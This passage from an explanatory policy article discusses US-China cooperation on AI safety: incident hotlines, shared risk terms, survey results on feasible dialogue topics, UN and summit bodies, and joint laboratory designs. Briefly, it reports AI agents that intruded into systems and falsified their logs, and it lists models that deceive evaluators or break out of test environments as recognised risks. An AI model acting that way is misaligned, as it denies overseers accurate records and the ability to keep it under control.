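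It is also unclear who would answer a call. Triolo suggests technical staff based in existing safety institutions or new regulators. The obvious American candidate is the testing centre whose senior officials may move to the White House. The association that represents China's safety institutes had no staff of its own when researchers studied it in 2025. Xiao would begin more simply, with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

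Her reason is an "expertise-authority gap": the people who best understand advanced AI work for companies and universities, while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them, because they cannot pass on information they don't have.

The channel would help researchers only if some of the information reached them. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive details, so officials will probably want to keep the notices secret. They could still publish a short account once the danger had passed, as software companies often do after fixing a security flaw. A laboratory in Kenya or Brazil could then test whether the same failure occurs in the models it uses.

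Before the Shenzhen meeting, Christopher LaRoche asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A telephone line alone does not solve this problem. A government could share the agents' logs, but the July agents had falsified theirs. Researchers from both countries could develop records that agents cannot alter and practise using them in a staged accident. Under the four-risk test, such verification work is relatively safe for rivals to share.

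### Shared terms and feasible topics

CICIR, a Beijing think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. The incident channel already needs such terms, because two governments that define "loss of control" differently will not report the same events.

China and the United States describe technical failures in more similar terms than they do general aims. China's latest AI safety framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. American companies worry about the same things. The framework is guidance, however, and does not give outside evaluators a continuing right to watch a model being trained. Amodei has proposed such a right for American laboratories.

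General terms are harder to agree on. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the talks as a fellow at the research group GovAI, warns that "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry from foreigners. An agreement that hides such a difference may fail the first time someone relies on it. A shared glossary would work better if each entry included examples that both sides had classified separately before comparing answers.

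Kimmel also asked two groups of specialists what the official talks should cover. One group had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other was involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups scored 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue could make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

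Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The people in unofficial talks were more optimistic on nearly every topic. Neither group is neutral, since the officials have seen negotiations fail and the others have chosen to spend their time on talks that may one day work.

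When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state groups
- nuclear risk

The two governments find weapons risks easiest to discuss because neither wants terrorists to have a pathogen, but detailed tests for those risks are among the hardest to share. Officials could therefore agree on the danger and still leave scientists very little to do together. Fixing security flaws in open-source software suits joint work better, because both countries use the same programs and the fixes are public. The partners would still need a strict rule on how quickly to disclose a flaw, since either government could exploit it before the fix was ready.

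Kimmel recommends a working group on one or two narrow subjects that begins with easy exchanges of information and moves on to technical cooperation. He also wants the US government to ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did when setting up its new trade board with China. This would let researchers without political connections, such as a small university group, explain which safety project needs a Chinese partner without needing an invitation to a private dialogue.

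MacCarthy and Schonander favour an exchange without bargaining. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, then decide for itself what to adopt. The talks would exclude export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open models, and Chinese access to American models. This avoids the subjects most likely to wreck the talks, but it also leaves out the access that many researchers need most, so a Chinese team might hear how Americans test a model that it still could not use.

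Xiao's proposals go further towards joint research. She reports that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become increasingly limited. She wants a technical working group that meets regularly, and meetings online or in third countries where experts can disagree openly. She writes that researchers should not have to worry that taking part in good faith will make future travel harder or harm their institutions. It would take little effort for both governments to promise in writing that attendance would not count against anyone's visa, though some doctoral students might still hesitate until they knew border officials were aware of the promise.

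### The case against relying on the talks

American critics doubt that Beijing will give up anything. As Kimmel describes their view, long negotiations delay changes that China does not want, and dialogue lets a government look responsible without binding itself. They cite the 2015 agreement in which both countries promised not to support hackers who steal trade secrets for commercial gain. It was short-lived and depended on each side's "intent", which neither trusted the other to judge.

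A crisis could also end the talks suddenly. China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate discussions after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States the following year, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI hotline could fail in a crisis in the same way.

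Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that September's results were nearly the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. A lead may therefore make the country in front more willing to cooperate while giving the one behind a reason to refuse limits. Kimmel sees a parallel in nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity before it negotiates.

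The critics have a strong case against a treaty that would require either country to trust the other's intentions, but a weaker one against exchanges that are useful even if the other side breaks its promises. If American and Chinese evaluators compare a testing method and the talks then collapse, both still have the better method. Researchers could reduce the damage from a sudden break by publishing as they go instead of waiting for a final report.

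### India, the UN and Shanghai

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was far more open than talks between two powers, which leave out most of the world's researchers. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including China and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the statement in Paris a year earlier. The Indian declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits and contained only voluntary commitments, which probably made it easier for the US government to accept. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, still rejected global governance of AI at the summit.

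Holding the summit in Delhi shortened the journey for many people who miss meetings in Europe or America because of distance and visas. It was less convenient for Chinese scientists because it coincided with the Lunar New Year. The larger problem is that a summit has no permanent laboratory, scientific staff or research budget. Researchers may find partners there, but they must look elsewhere for money, and the next host can choose different priorities.

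In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. All UN member states can take part in the Dialogue, where they can discuss policy but not impose it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Scientists could apply through an open call. The Secretary-General then proposed a list, which the General Assembly approved. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This rule widens participation by limiting Americans to 5% of the seats, far below their share of the research on AI bias.

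In February 2026 the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. Two Americans joined the panel anyway, as did two Chinese scientists. As with the second International AI Safety Report, researchers took part despite their government's refusal.

The panel's task is to assess existing research in a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. Scientists can be considered for membership without their own government's approval, which removes one obstacle to taking part. But the panel has no grants for experiments and cannot make a company provide access to a model. A member from a poor country can help interpret the evidence but may still lack the computers needed to contribute new research.

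In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and China launched it there a year later. Chinese officials presented it partly as a way to help poorer countries gain access to AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

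Such an organisation could be more useful to a university in one of those countries than another declaration if it brought training, computing power and help with Chinese open models. Those benefits depend on its budget and on who controls it. If China pays most of the costs, other members will need a say in choosing scientists and projects, and a rule that lets researchers publish results that embarrass a Chinese developer.

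According to Xiao, some people in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI. The G7 has also discussed an American-led group to shape AI rules. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep both WAICO and the G7 idea separate from the bilateral talks. That protects the talks, but it leaves researchers in Asia and Africa facing two competing sets of institutions. WAICO may remove the cost barrier for a Kenyan scientist while making her American colleagues wary of joining the project.

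### Proposals for a joint laboratory

None of these bodies gives scientists from rival countries a shared place to work. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues considered an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together and give them large computers and access to advanced models. The main difficulties they saw were that companies might refuse to expose their models and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

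A more radical plan avoids the first difficulty by having the laboratory build the models itself. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one international facility the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, with member states stopping all such work elsewhere. This would also end the race between countries. But every leading government would have to shut down part of its own industry, and the American government has rejected far milder forms of international control.

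A laboratory that did only safety research would be easier to start, and older scientific projects show some of the choices involved. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, bars military work under its founding convention and makes its results public. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, opened with both Iran and Israel among its members. But politically neutral laboratories can still exclude scientists for political reasons. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and many scientists at Russian institutes lost their places in its experiments.

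The choice of host matters even more for AI because American law, including the November rules on remote access, applies to American chips abroad. A laboratory in Switzerland or Singapore with Chinese members would probably need an American exemption before those members could use its best machines. It could buy Chinese chips instead, but then American researchers might have to ask their universities' lawyers whether they could work there. The founding agreement should settle these questions of access before anyone pays for a building.

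Members would also have to share the costs. At the fusion project ITER, Europe pays about 45% and the other six members about 9% each. If a safety laboratory cost $500 million a year, a 9% share would be $45 million, far too much for most poor countries. CERN links contributions to national income, which would work better for a mix of rich and poor members. Separating access from payment would still be important, so that a good proposal from Nepal did not have to wait behind a weak one from a major donor.

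There are at least three ways to organise such a project:

| Design | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory in a neutral country | Researchers lack a common workplace and large computers | Export rules, high costs and sudden political exclusion |
| Linked national laboratories | Governments fear letting rivals near their own machines | Countries without a laboratory have no way in |
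| A fund for grants and computing time | Small research groups lack money | Companies still control access to their best models |

The fund would probably be the quickest to set up and would reach the most countries. If China's government helped found it, Chinese scientists could take its money with less fear of breaking their country's rules on foreign non-profits. Linked laboratories suit rivals better when a project needs hardware that neither side wants the other to touch. A single site offers the most personal contact, as the joint nuclear experiment of 1988 did.

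Members could publish their work on open models for anyone to use, so ownership of those results need not be difficult. A company might lend a closed model only if researchers used it on a monitored system, took away scores instead of full answers, and delayed publication to give the company time to fix any weakness. The laboratory would need to set a deadline for that delay, or a developer could hold back an unwelcome finding indefinitely.

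Security rules could still undo much of the benefit. If members vet staff by nationality, they will exclude some of the people they built the laboratory for. They could instead divide the work by sensitivity, letting every member's scientists do open-model research and limiting dangerous tests to a smaller, individually approved group. Governments would have to accept that a spy might get into the open section, but the methods there would already be published and the models available to download.
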